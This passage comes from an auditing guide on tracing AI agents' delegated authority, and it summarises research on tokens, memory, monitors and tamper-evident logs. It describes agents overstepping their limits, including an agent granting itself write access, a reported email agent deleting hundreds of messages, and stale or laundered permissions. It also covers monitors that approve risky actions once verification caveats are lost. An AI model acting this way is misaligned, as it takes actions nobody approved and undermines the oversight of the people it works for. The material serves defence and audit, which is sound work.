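| Authority traceable to a human grant | Partial | Token Exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
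| Delegation can only narrow | No | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Credential tied to its holder | Partial | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Short-lived credentials | Yes | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, Token Exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Automatic key rotation | Partial or no | SPIFFE |
| Withdrawal reaches the services | Partial or no | None |
| Complete, tamper-evident audit | Partial or no | None |
| Enforcement outside the model | Partial | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

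"Partial or no" marks places where two of Dantuluri and Sundi's tables disagree about MCP. The ratings are their interpretations of specifications, and they invite readers to challenge them. The rating for macaroons on the first row seems generous, since a macaroon traces back to the server's key and may not identify any person. The empty rows are probably the most important result for an auditor, because a company could combine all nine and still have to build much of its withdrawal and audit system itself.

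Real services may also fall short of the specifications, and a signed chain has no effect at a server that doesn't require one. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study led by H. Zhou, which found that over 40% of 7,973 live remote MCP servers exposed tools without authentication. All 119 OAuth-enabled servers the team tested had at least one authentication flaw. Prakash cites an earlier scan by the security company Knostic, in which none of about 2,000 servers had authentication. The samples differ, so the two figures do not establish a trend.

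Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker of about 160 lines of code that stands between agents and tools. Each time one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived token tied to the receiving agent, and it checks that token at every call. The broker withstood 11 planned attacks and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Across 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

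Some of these numbers were close to certain in advance. Random guesses almost never produce a valid HMAC code, so 200,000 failed guesses mainly show that the implementation has no obvious bug. The figure of 1.5 is the average size of the delegated tasks in the simulation. The comparison system had none of the eight protections, so it was almost bound to fail.

Despite its reported success against confused deputies, the broker can refuse only calls that exceed the token's limits. A hijacked payroll agent with permission to change overtime could still change the wrong employee's figure within those limits. The team has not yet tested the broker inside the toolkits or with a live model. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they have not released the broker's code.

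### How a chain breaks

An agent can replace the delegation chain with a fresh token. For example, the payroll agent might receive a properly limited token from the records agent, then ask the authorization server for a token in its own name instead. OAuth allows this, and Kasselman and colleagues treat it as a normal option for agents that act on their own behalf. The new token is valid, but its authority traces back to the server's decision about the agent. An auditor who sees only this token will find a short, valid chain and no sign of the earlier delegation.

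Token exchange can also lose the original delegation chain, depending on whether the server's policy is to include earlier actors in the new token. Prakash criticises exchange for losing the chain, whereas Dantuluri and Sundi rate it as preserving one. The auditor should check the server's issue record to see which credentials the agent presented. If the agent presented only its own, the earlier chain ended at that exchange.

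An individual IETF draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), would make such gaps easier to find. Each issuer that adds a visible actor would sign a receipt for that hop and link it to the previous receipt. The recipient could then check earlier hops without relying only on the latest issuer.

Suppose an agent in the middle of the chain, the records agent, cannot be verified because it runs on an API key that several programs share. The auditor cannot tell which program made the hand-over. With a Biscuit token, the auditor can still establish that whoever used the key did not widen the permissions, because the token's restrictions hold regardless of who appended them. If a server instead issues a new token at each hop and kept no record of this one, the auditor cannot establish that either.

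Chains also become harder to interpret when an agent serves several people. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation can branch and merge, so the records may form a graph instead of a line. Suppose an HR officer asks an agent to read a personnel file, and a recruiter asks the same agent to email an outside agency. The agent has a valid chain for reading the file and another for sending the email. If it emails the file's contents to the agency, both calls can pass their checks even though neither person authorized the disclosure.

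A delegation chain alone can't show that combination. Surapani and colleagues use one graph to record who passed authority to whom and a separate one to record where information came from and where it could go. An auditor needs the second graph to learn that the email's text came from the personnel file.

When an agent delegates to several helpers, they can together exceed a limit that each one respects. For example, an orchestrating agent with a $5.00 budget could give three helpers $5.00 each. Every chain would pass the narrowing check, since no helper has a larger budget than its parent, but together the helpers could spend $15.00. AIP treats a budget as a ceiling for each token and leaves other software to track the total. The auditor should therefore add up sibling branches, at least for money and anything else an agent can use up.

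Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can also keep working after its parent has changed the plan. The delegated agent's token may remain valid even though the parent treats the job as cancelled.

Withdrawing authority is more complicated when delegations form a graph. Zhou and Zhang's VERA system lets someone withdraw one delegation but keeps the agent's access if another independent path still authorizes it. This is sensible when two managers have separately approved the same agent. But if one manager withdraws her approval, the auditor must determine which path each later action relied on. An action for her task should not become legitimate because the other manager approved something else.

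Even in a straight chain, withdrawing authority may not invalidate tokens that agents already have. AIP verifiers check tokens locally, so they may keep accepting a withdrawn token until it expires, as a file server may if it skips introspection. Prakash relies on token lifetimes under an hour, which is still long enough for a payroll agent to make many changes, and leaves a full withdrawal mechanism to a later version.

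Kasselman and colleagues require services that receive a withdrawal notice to stop using the affected tokens, but make subscribing to these notices optional. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that checks for withdrawal at every call and rejects tokens derived from a withdrawn one. The drawback is that every call must go through the broker, including calls to other companies' tools.

### The cost of carrying the whole chain

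Each delegation in Prakash's tests added roughly 340 to 380 bytes to the token. With five delegations, the token was 2,196 bytes in Python and 2,448 in Rust. At that rate, it would reach 4 KB after nine or ten delegations. Above that size, AIP lets an agent send a reference to the token instead. Prakash gives 8 KB as the limit for web request headers, which would allow about twenty delegations. Size is therefore unlikely to matter for short chains, although delegations with longer reasons or more detailed restrictions would use up the space sooner.

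Loss of privacy is the more serious drawback. A full chain can reveal to every service that receives it who the manager is, how the company divides work among its agents, and what each agent may spend. The reason AIP requires could make this worse. A reason such as "correct overtime after Ms Ito's complaint" would help the payroll auditor, but an outside calendar service doesn't need it.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend sending as little personal information as possible and hiding the user's identity from unrelated services. They prefer opaque tokens where a service needs only limited information, and advise services to log a token's identifier or fingerprint instead of the full token. A company could follow this advice by storing the complete delegation chain itself and sending outsiders only a reference.

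The outside service would then have to ask the company about each token, or trust it. An auditor would depend on the company to keep the original records and hand over the right ones. If the token also includes a fingerprint of the complete chain, the auditor can detect any alteration but can't use the fingerprint to restore a chain the company has deleted.

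## Finding out how a permission was acquired and whether it still applies

If a company never kept a delegation chain, or has deleted it, an auditor can trace the permission back to the event that created it. For the payroll agent, the auditor needs the records listed on the worksheet: the access list's change log, the log of approvals and withdrawals, and the task register.

### From the permission back to the decision

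To trace the agent's write access at noon on 12 May 2026, the auditor works through these steps:

1. Find the entry that allows the write. If it names a group and not the agent, trace both the group's entry and the agent's membership of the group.
2. Find the change that created the entry. If somebody removed the right and later restored it, start from the restoration.
3. Identify the author of the change, check whether anyone else could use that account, and confirm that the author had the right to edit the list.
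4. Look up the approval that the change cites, in the approval system itself. It should predate the change, come from someone entitled to give it, and match the agent, the folder and the right.
5. Read which task and period the approval covers, and compare them with what the agent was doing at noon.
6. Work forwards from the approval to noon, looking for a withdrawal, a closed task or changed instructions.

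Step 3 can lead to a second trace, because somebody also granted the right to edit the list. The auditor should decide in advance where to stop, for example at the company's appointment of its payroll managers.

For step 6, Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking the approval time, the token and task lifetimes, the stage of the work, the number of times the agent has acted, the last policy check and any revocation, because a call that was valid at the start of a task may be invalid by the fiftieth step.

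### The trace under H2 and H4

Suppose the company's records contain the following:

| Record | H2 | H4 |
|---|---|---|
| Change that added write access | 30 March, by an IT administrator | 6 May, by the payroll agent |
| Approval cited | A-1986, by the manager | None |
| Task and period | An earlier overtime correction, with no end date | None |
| Task register | Correction closed on 10 April | No matching task |
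| Author's right to edit the list | Part of the administrator's job | Approval A-1702, "add new payroll staff" |

Under H2, the trace leads to a real decision by someone entitled to make it. The agent had authority to write from 30 March to 10 April, and has had only the permission since then. Its writes after 10 April need a closer look because they had no current approval, though the manager might have agreed to some of them if asked.

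Under H4, the first trace ends at the agent's own edit. The second trace follows the agent's right to edit the list back to A-1702. That approval let the agent add new payroll staff, but the agent is not a member of staff, so it had no approval to add itself. The auditor can therefore decide this version of H4 even without the company's ban on agents creating write entries for themselves. If A-1702 had been worded "maintain the access list", the auditor would have found the right document but still not known whether it covered the edit.

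An agent may gain the means to act without a new human decision, for example by reusing a saved approval, obtaining a new resource that has powers of its own, or relying on a mistaken note in its memory. The change log may show nothing unusual when this happens.

### Approvals kept across tasks

Some agents save a user's approvals to avoid asking the same question repeatedly. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed eight production coding agents and found that approvals can persist across tasks and sessions, so later actions go ahead without the consent they would otherwise need.

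This is the same problem as in H2, except that the leftover approval may be in the agent's own settings. An auditor who reads only the payroll folder's access list would miss it there, so the auditor should also ask for the saved approvals and trace each one to the request the user answered.

One fix is to end each permission when the work that justified it ends. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor that sits between a coding agent and its tools. A written contract for each task lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, and which events close each request.

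In the paper's main example, an agent is adding a timeout setting to one file and finds it must also edit a second. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file, operation and grant. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's options and rejects any later attempt to use it. The agent cannot reopen the grant by giving a reason, and a new grant needs a trusted event, such as a person's approval or the start of a new phase.

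In tests, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse a closed grant, while a system with the same grants but no revocation permitted all 10. The second result was almost certain in advance, since nothing in that system could end a grant. The more useful finding is that the two systems completed the same number of tasks, although the sample was small.

PORTICO also depends on a closing event that software can observe. In coding work, that event can be the tests passing, but a payroll correction may have no such event until somebody closes the task. If the contract allows access for too long, PORTICO will allow it for that long too.

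Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests tire users, who then choose broad "remember my approval" options. Those saved approvals can remain in effect after the task ends.

### Resources an agent obtains while running

An agent that rents a server, opens an account, receives an API key or starts another agent may gain permissions that the original grant did not include. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, imagine a task with permission to spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only computing instance. The order, payment and delivery receipt are all valid, but the instance comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks.

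Payment records cannot reveal this problem, because identical records can lead to resources with different powers. Zhu and Wang prove this with an argument similar to the earlier one about access lists.

Cloud providers already separate some of these decisions. Amazon's cloud service, for example, treats permission to launch a machine separately from permission to give that machine a particular role. Zhu and Wang extend the idea to many kinds of resource by splitting an acquisition into six events:

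1. Propose: the system authorizes the agent's attempt to obtain something.
2. Reserve: it sets aside the money or other limited resource that the attempt will use.
3. Dispatch: it sends the order to the provider.
4. Quarantine: a broker receives the result and keeps it out of the agent's reach.
5. Resolve: software reads authenticated data from the provider to establish what the resource can actually do.
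6. Activate: a monitor compares those powers, and everything the agent already holds, with the limits on the task, and makes a new authorization decision.

If the monitor activates the resource, the agent receives a handle to it and never the raw credential. The broker checks every later use.

A task's limits can apply to combinations of resources. A task might allow an agent to hold a tool that reads sensitive data or a tool that publishes externally, but never both. Checking each tool separately would not catch an agent holding both. Similarly, an agent limited to one active helper could enrol four free ones under different names, and a spending limit would not stop it.

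Zhu and Wang prove eight properties of the design:

- A quarantined resource gives the agent no usable authority.
- Every active resource traces back to an original grant.
- Obtaining resources cannot widen authority beyond the task's limits.
- Splitting one acquisition into several does not evade those limits.
- A crash or retry cannot activate the same result twice.
- A refund returns the money without making room for new authority.
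- Authority does not carry over automatically when the policy or identity behind it changes.
- The effects of using a resource stay within its current authorization.

The proofs assume that every acquisition and every later use goes through the broker, that nobody can forge the provider's data, and that the system recognises when several names belong to one party. They also assume that the resolver never underestimates what a resource can do, which may be hard to ensure. Zhu and Wang compared their requirements with 32 units of material from five sources, and no single unit supplied everything an activation decision needs. When information is missing, the design leaves the resource in quarantine, which is safe but may block legitimate work.

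In tests on five classes of resource, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang then connected the design to Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases caused an unauthorized start request. They defined these cases themselves, so the results mostly confirm that the software follows its own rules.

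Most auditors will not find such a system, but they can still ask for the order that created the resource, the provider's record of the powers it had on delivery, and the decision that let the agent use it. If the company has only the order, auditors can report that the agent had permission to obtain the resource, but not that anyone approved the powers that came with it.

### Mistaken permissions in an agent's memory

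A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so long-running agents save notes and work from them later. In a step called consolidation, a model rewrites conversations, documents and tool results as shorter notes. This step can lose a restriction or produce a record of a permission that nobody gave. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites a news report about an email agent. According to the report, the agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting when its software compressed its context in February 2026, and it then deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had asked it only to review.

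A company may reasonably let an agent store almost anything. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to store information from authority for that information to influence a later action. The payroll agent may need to keep an employee's email about her overtime, but the email does not authorize a change to her pay.

Cerruti and colleagues built a benchmark, EAL-Bench, to measure how often ordinary note-taking creates false permissions without an attacker. One model, the writer, turns an organisation's history of grants, amendments and withdrawals into a memory. A second model, the executor, later receives a request and that memory, but not the history. A hidden ledger determines from the history which requests are authorized. The requests come in pairs that differ in one detail, and only one request in each pair is authorized.

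In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a record in the company's purchasing system lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". That record can't change the permission, but the writer adds refreshments to the memory anyway. The executor then orders $6,000 of refreshments.

The researchers tested seven writers, including Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, on cases from procurement, cybersecurity and finance. Some writers received the whole history at once. Others updated the memory after each new batch of messages and could not reread earlier batches. The memory was either free text or typed, meaning that it had fixed fields such as vendor, amount and expiry date. These are the averages across the three domains:

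| Memory | Unauthorized requests carried out | Authorized requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, whole history at once | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated in batches | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Typed, whole history at once | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Typed, updated in batches | 27.7% | 94.5% |

Typed memory that the writer updated in batches had the worst results, even though it looks the most like a proper permissions register. Across all three domains, these memories wrongly showed 642 of 2,772 unauthorized requests (23.2%) as authorized. The rate was 45.4% in finance, 25.9% in procurement and 10.5% in cybersecurity.

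Once a false permission was in the memory, the executors acted on it in 386 of 390 trials. The researchers then replaced each faulty memory with a correct one and repeated the same requests. This time the executors carried out only 1 of the 390. Nothing else had changed, so the errors in memory caused nearly all of these actions.

The 99.0% figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the executors. They used only models that made no mistakes when the memory was correct, and such models will probably follow a faulty memory too. Still, an auditor should not expect the executor to catch an error made by the model that wrote the notes.

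In procurement and finance, most errors occurred when the writer mistook a restatement of a permission for a new decision. In a set of procurement histories that differed only in how often someone restated an old permission, the false-permission rate was 0.5% with no restatements, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four. In cybersecurity, errors usually occurred when the writer tried to record a genuine change, such as a withdrawal, but produced invalid data, so the system kept the old memory.

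An agent can also record permissions whose only source is its own log. The researchers fed lines about the executor's decisions back to the writer for three rounds. Writers created 171 permission records that cited only those lines, compared with 4 in a control group that received neutral messages. The share of unauthorized requests that the executor carried out rose by less than three percentage points, but the share of legitimate requests it carried out ended 14.3 points below the control group's. An auditor should therefore check whether the source cited for a permission in an agent's memory is the agent itself.

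### What the repairs cost

Cerruti and colleagues tried several repairs on typed memory updated in batches:

| Repair | Unauthorized requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only records whose sources are all entitled to grant permission | 23.5% → 7.3% | 93.1% → 53.2% |
| Have the writer extract changes, and let ordinary code apply them | 23.4% → 9.3% | 93.0% → 68.6% |
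| Instruct the writer to record only permissions from authorized approvers | 27.7% → 13.5% | 94.5% → 92.2% |
| Rebuild the memory from the full history every three batches | 27.7% → 4.3% | 94.5% → 96.0% |

The starting figures differ because the first two rows pool all requests, while the last two give each domain equal weight.

The source filter blocked much legitimate work because it deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague. In finance, only 28% of legitimate requests went through. The second repair lowered that figure to 24%, mainly because writers failed to extract valid permissions.

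The instruction did little harm on average, but it raised the rate of unauthorized actions in cybersecurity from 10.5% to 20.4%. Writers given the instruction produced more invalid updates, so more old permissions stayed in place. A company would need to know which kind of error its agent makes before using it.

Rebuilding from the full history gave the best results but required up to three times as much input text for the writer. Its success depended on timing. In a smaller procurement test, the rate of unauthorized actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

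Giving the executor the whole history instead of a memory is not reliable. In a separate check, executors that read the raw cybersecurity history carried out 43 of 128 unauthorized requests. The cases were synthetic, so error rates in real companies may be quite different.

### Keeping the source attached to a memory

Consolidation can also preserve a statement but lose who made it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthMem-Bench, a set of 350 pairs of histories that isolates this error. In each pair, the user makes a statement in one history, while in the other the same statement comes only from a source that cannot decide the matter, such as an outside report or the assistant's suggestion. Both histories may produce the note "The user lives in Seattle", but only the user's own statement would justify changing the user's profile.

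The team tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one statement gained authority that its source did not have. The exception used GPT-5.5 and avoided the error by retaining none of the 350 statements from unauthorized sources.

On average, the models wrongly raised the authority of 17.8% of the statements from unauthorized sources. This understates the problem, because the models kept only 26.0% of those statements in any form and raised the authority of about two-thirds of the ones they kept. The methods adapt instructions from products such as Mem0 and Letta to a common test, so the results do not measure those products as sold.

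Zhan and colleagues then had software find the message that supported each memory and attach a label based on who had sent it. In a test that ran from writing the memory to taking the action, the labels reduced the rate of unauthorized actions from 16.9% to 0.0%. Success on legitimate tasks was 39.7% without the labels and 40.0% with them. The labels don't appear to have lowered the success rate, but the system failed about 60% of legitimate tasks either way, and a drop might be more visible in a system that worked better.

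*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, by Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), turns the idea into a rule that consolidation may not raise a source's authority. Suppose a memory m contains a claim q, supported by the sources o₁ to oₙ. Then:

auth(q, m) ≤ min{auth(o₁), …, auth(oₙ)}

The sources rank, from lowest to highest authority, as unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. If a note supporting a payment to some account draws on both a web page and the user's past behaviour, it has only the authority of the web page, the lower-ranked of the two. The only exception is a confirmation that the platform itself has recorded for the same person, target, type of action and scope.

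The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF) applies the rule before each tool call. An external source is enough to justify reading something, but purchases, credential changes and other actions with outside effects require the user's confirmation. PPMF stores its labels separately from the memory's text, so the words "user-confirmed" on a web page don't change the label.

In synthetic tests with memories written by the model Qwen2.5-14B, attackers caused an unauthorized action in 93.3% of cases when there was no defence. PPMF blocked every unauthorized high-risk action in the reported tests where its labels were intact, and it still allowed legitimate actions that had a confirmation. However, every legitimate high-risk test case included a recorded confirmation, so the tests don't show how often PPMF would refuse a user whose agreement the platform hadn't recorded. The rule would also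 fail if the platform attached the wrong label.

Cerruti and colleagues also point out that a source label can correctly identify the person who gave a permission while the memory has the wrong scope or expiry date, or omits a later withdrawal. Even after their source filter had removed every record with an unauthorized source, the memories still showed 5.4% of unauthorized requests as permitted. In H2, too, a source label would correctly name the manager but not show that her approval had expired when its task ended.

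### Hand-offs that lose the word "unverified"

Many systems use a second model, called a monitor, to approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions. The monitor often receives only a summary of the evidence. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested what happens when that summary keeps the claim that an action is authorized but drops the note that nobody has verified the claim.

The main test used 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to a company dashboard, and 16 safe ones. Each risky action would be legitimate with verified authorization. Eleven models acted as monitors and saw the same action and claim, with or without a note that the claim was unverified and came from the planning agent. These are approval rates for the risky actions from five of the monitors:

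| Monitor | Note kept | Note lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.9% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.0% | 99.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Five of the eleven monitors responded clearly to the note. Most of the others, like Mistral-7B, already approved most of the risky actions while the note was there. Many of the models are small or old, so these rates may not apply to the strongest current systems. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the newer models tested, showed the largest change.

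Ordinary software often loses the note without any attack. Five models that compressed text for storage lost the note's meaning in 36% to 90% of their outputs. Hu then passed the claims through a summariser and a memory compressor before three monitors judged them. The monitors' approval rates for risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%.

A better summariser kept the wording about verification in 98% of cases, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries tended to state the authorization first and put the caveat in a separate sentence at the end. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of risky actions when the note only named the claim's source ("requester-reported"), compared with 16% when the note marked the claim as unverified.

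Cautious wording also caused monitors to refuse safe requests. With the note in place, Llama-3.1-8B approved 40% of the safe actions instead of 70%, and in the test of the full sequence, Qwen2.5-14B refused all of them. Hu also instructed the monitors to accept only verified authorization. This removed the effect of losing the note for two Qwen models, increased it for a third, and led Llama-3.1-8B to refuse many safe actions whose authorization had been verified. Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim, but did not build or test a complete system that does so.

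### Checking an agent's statement that it was authorized

An agent may produce several notes saying the manager approved its access. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, count two records as independent only if they trace back to entirely separate recognised sources, so three summaries of one email count as one piece of evidence. They also distinguish between whether a system has stored a statement, whether the stated source wrote it, and whether the evidence supports it, none of which guarantees that the statement is true.

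He and Yu tested this approach on 24 hand-written cases. Their rules released none of the 19 unsupported statements as fact and kept all five supported ones, while a simpler rule based on source tags released 18 of the 19. The cases were already in structured form, so the test doesn't show how well software could extract such statements from a real agent's text.

An auditor can apply the same principle without this software. An agent's statement that it was authorized, whether in its memory, a summary or its log, is a claim to check against the issuer's record. If the payroll agent's memory contains "manager approved write access, A-2207", the auditor looks up A-2207 in the approval system and confirms that it came from the manager, covers this agent, folder and task, and was still in force at noon. If the approval log has no such entry, or is missing for that period, the agent's note can't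 replace the missing record, just as the chat confirmation couldn't for email tx-23.

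## Reconstructing an agent's steps from logs

Suppose the auditor looks up A-2207 and finds a genuine, current approval for the payroll agent to correct this month's overtime. The agent had authority to write to the folder at noon, but neither the approval nor a delegation chain records what it wrote. To find out, the auditor needs logs of the agent's actions, preferably from more than one system.

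### What a log entry should hold

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by its chain of principals, operation, target, arguments, delegated scope, context and audit evidence. In the payroll case, a usable entry for one change might look like this:

| Field | Example | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | payroll-agent-7, version 3.2 | To find the model and instructions in use at the time |
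| Principal | manager@company.example | To see on whose behalf the agent acted |
| Tool | Payroll file editor, "update" | To identify the kind of action |
| Arguments | Employee E-118, overtime, 10 to 14 hours | To see the intended effect |
| Grant reference | A-2207 | To look up the approval |
| Token identifier | tok-4c19 | To look up the issue record |
| Time | 12:00:07 UTC | To put events in order |
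| Correlation identifier | req-8801 | To find the same request in other logs |
| Result | Accepted | To tell a completed change from an attempt |

Without the arguments, the entry would show only that the agent changed something in the payroll file. The entry should also include the agent's version, which is easy to forget, because a company may update an agent several times between an action and the audit.

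### Matching entries in both directions

The agent's software creates the correlation identifier and sends it with the request, and the file server copies it into its own log. Suppose the two logs contain the following for the minutes after noon:

| Identifier | Agent's log | File server's log |
|---|---|---|
| req-8801 | Set E-118's overtime to 14 hours | The same change |
| req-8802 | Set E-203's overtime to 9 hours | The same change, and a new bank account for E-203 |
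| req-8803 | Set E-341's overtime to 6 hours | No entry |
| None | No entry | Set E-412's overtime to 30 hours, using tok-4c19 |

An auditor who checks each entry in the agent's log against the file server's log will find the problems with req-8802 and req-8803. To find the change to E-412, the auditor also has to check each entry in the file server's log against the agent's.

The mismatches need different follow-up. For req-8802, the file server's log is better evidence of the effect, and the auditor must find out whether the editing tool has a bug or the agent's log is wrong. The agent may never have sent req-8803, or the file server may have refused it or lost the log entry. The change to E-412 came from the payroll agent or from another program that had the agent's token. Because tok-4c19 works only with a particular private key, the file server's record of the key check can help the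 auditor work out which program made the change.

The auditor then checks that every token identifier in the file server's log has an issue record in the authorization server's log. If a token has no issue record, someone may have forged it with a key stolen from the authorization server. A token that was issued but doesn't appear in the file server's log may have gone unused, or the log may have a gap.

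Clocks on different machines disagree, so it is safer to match entries by identifier first and use times as a check. An agent that receives no reply may retry the request, which leaves two entries for one intended change. The auditor then has to check whether the file server applied the change twice.

### Hash chains

Matching is of little use if somebody can edit the logs afterwards. The simplest protection is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. For log entries e₁, e₂ and so on, the logging software computes:

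- h₁ = H(e₁)
- h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)
- h₃ = H(h₂, e₃), and so on to the end of the log.

h₂ and every value after it will no longer match if somebody later changes e₂. An auditor who holds the final value can detect the change by recomputing the chain.

However, checking one entry requires processing every later entry in the log. To confirm that e₃ belongs to a chain of 10,000 entries, the auditor needs h₂, e₃ and all 9,997 entries after it. This is slow and exposes thousands of payroll entries to someone who asked about one.

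### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree solves both problems by combining fingerprints in pairs. With eight entries, the software first computes a fingerprint for each entry (L1 to L8), then one for each pair, and continues until a single value, the root, remains:

```
                    root
              /              \
         N1234                N5678
        /     \              /     \
     N12       N34        N56       N78
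    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   L1   L2   L3   L4    L5   L6   L7   L8
```

Suppose the auditor already has the root and wants to check entry 3. The company supplies the entry and three fingerprints: L4, N12 and N5678. The auditor computes:

1. L3 = H(0, e₃)
2. N34 = H(1, L3, L4)
3. N1234 = H(1, N12, N34)
4. root = H(1, N1234, N5678)

If the result equals the root the auditor already had, entry 3 is in the log, in that position and with exactly that content. The auditor can confirm this without seeing any other entry. The leading 0 and 1 prevent someone from passing off a combined fingerprint as an entry.

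Doubling the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof. A proof for a log of 10,000 entries takes 14 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, uses the same structure.

A similar proof shows that a log has only grown. If the auditor saved N1234 when the log had four entries, the company can supply N5678. The first four entries have not changed if the two combine to give the new root.

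### Why an outside party must hold a checkpoint

All of these checks compare the log with a root that the auditor trusts. If the company supplies both the root and the log, the comparison proves very little, because someone who controls the log could change entry 3, rebuild the tree and produce valid proofs for the altered version.

The usual remedy is a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's size and root at a given time. The company regularly sends checkpoints to someone outside its control, who can hold them without seeing any payroll data. A checkpoint protects only the entries logged before it, so with hourly checkpoints an attacker has up to an hour to rewrite a new entry.

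The company could also keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each auditor. Each version would pass every check on its own, so the auditors would find out only by comparing their checkpoints or by getting them from the same public place.

### Entries that nobody wrote

A log can pass every check and still lack an entry, as with the March emails. Suppose that under H4 the payroll agent adds itself to the folder's access list and doesn't log the edit, so its log has seven entries instead of eight. The software builds a valid tree over the seven, the outside party receives a genuine checkpoint, and every proof succeeds. If the agent's log is the only record, there is no evidence left for H4.

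Sequence numbers don't help if the agent's software assigns them, because it will number the seven entries from 1 to 7. The auditor needs the access list's change log, which the file server writes.

### "Right to History"

Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what AI agents do on their own computers. The paper presents PunkGo, a trusted program (the "kernel") to which agents submit their actions. For each submission, the kernel checks that the target is within the agent's declared limits, deducts from the agent's budget, adds an entry to a Merkle tree, and returns a receipt with the entry's number and fingerprint. The owner can also require a person's approval for certain actions, and the log then records the request and its outcome.

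PunkGo is meant to guarantee five properties:

- Append-only: nobody can change or delete an entry through the kernel.
- Completeness: every action that is within the agent's limits and budget gets an entry.
- Integrity: the root always matches the log's current contents.
- Boundary enforcement: the kernel commits no action outside the agent's limits.
- Energy conservation: no agent can spend more than its budget of "energy", a measure of computing resources.

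Zhang supports these claims with proof sketches and small tests. In one test, Zhang edited a stored entry directly, and its inclusion proof failed. In another, an agent submitted 15 permitted actions and 5 outside its limits, and the log recorded only the permitted ones.

That result meets the paper's definition of completeness, but an auditor would probably most want to see the five refused attempts, because an agent that keeps trying to reach files outside its task is a warning sign. Zhang deliberately left refusals out because the budget is supposed to discourage repeated attempts, but notes that a later version could log them.

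A more serious limit is that the kernel records what agents report without carrying out the action or checking that the reported result is real. Zhang also leaves confining the agent to other software. An agent with another way to reach a file could change it and submit nothing, so the completeness guarantee covers only submitted actions. PunkGo would help with H4 only if the agent had no other way to edit the access list.

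PunkGo also doesn't defend against someone with full control of the computer, who could stop the kernel, edit the storage and rebuild the tree. It can export signed checkpoints, but someone has to arrange for an outside party to keep them.

The overhead is small on a new log. On a desktop computer, the median time was 0.7 milliseconds for a read and 1.3 milliseconds for other actions, and the kernel handled roughly 390 to 450 actions a second. But these tests were all short and started from an empty log. The timings come from 200 actions of each type, and the throughput tests lasted five seconds, enough for about 2,000 entries. The software currently reloads all earlier fingerprints whenever it adds an entry, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries because it was too slow. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would reach that size in just over three months. Zhang thinks this can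 be fixed by loading only the fingerprints each step needs.

### Proof that a request was allowed

Even when a log entry includes a grant reference, the auditor must still work out whether the policy allowed that request. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose that the agent prove this before it acts by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it.

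With each request, the agent publishes a short statement:

x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t)

Here id is a fingerprint of the agent's secret key, h_q is a fingerprint of the request, h_c is a fingerprint of the circumstances, pid identifies the policy version, n is a single-use number, and t is the time. The proof shows that the agent knows the data behind all three fingerprints and that the policy allows this agent to make this request in these circumstances. A gateway checks the proof, then confirms that t is recent and that nobody has used n before.

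Each part of the statement blocks a specific misuse. Without h_q, for example, the agent could obtain a proof for a correction to E-118's overtime and use it to change E-203's bank account.

Even a valid proof covers only the request the agent described (q_auth), which may differ from the request the software then carries out (q_exec). The agent produces the proof before acting, so the proof cannot record or control what happens next. Circumstances can also change before the software acts, for instance if the manager withdraws her approval after the gateway has checked the proof.

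Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández separate authorization evidence, which shows that a policy allowed a request, from execution evidence, which shows what actually ran. They suggest signed execution receipts, trusted hardware or remote attestation for execution evidence, but leave the problem open.

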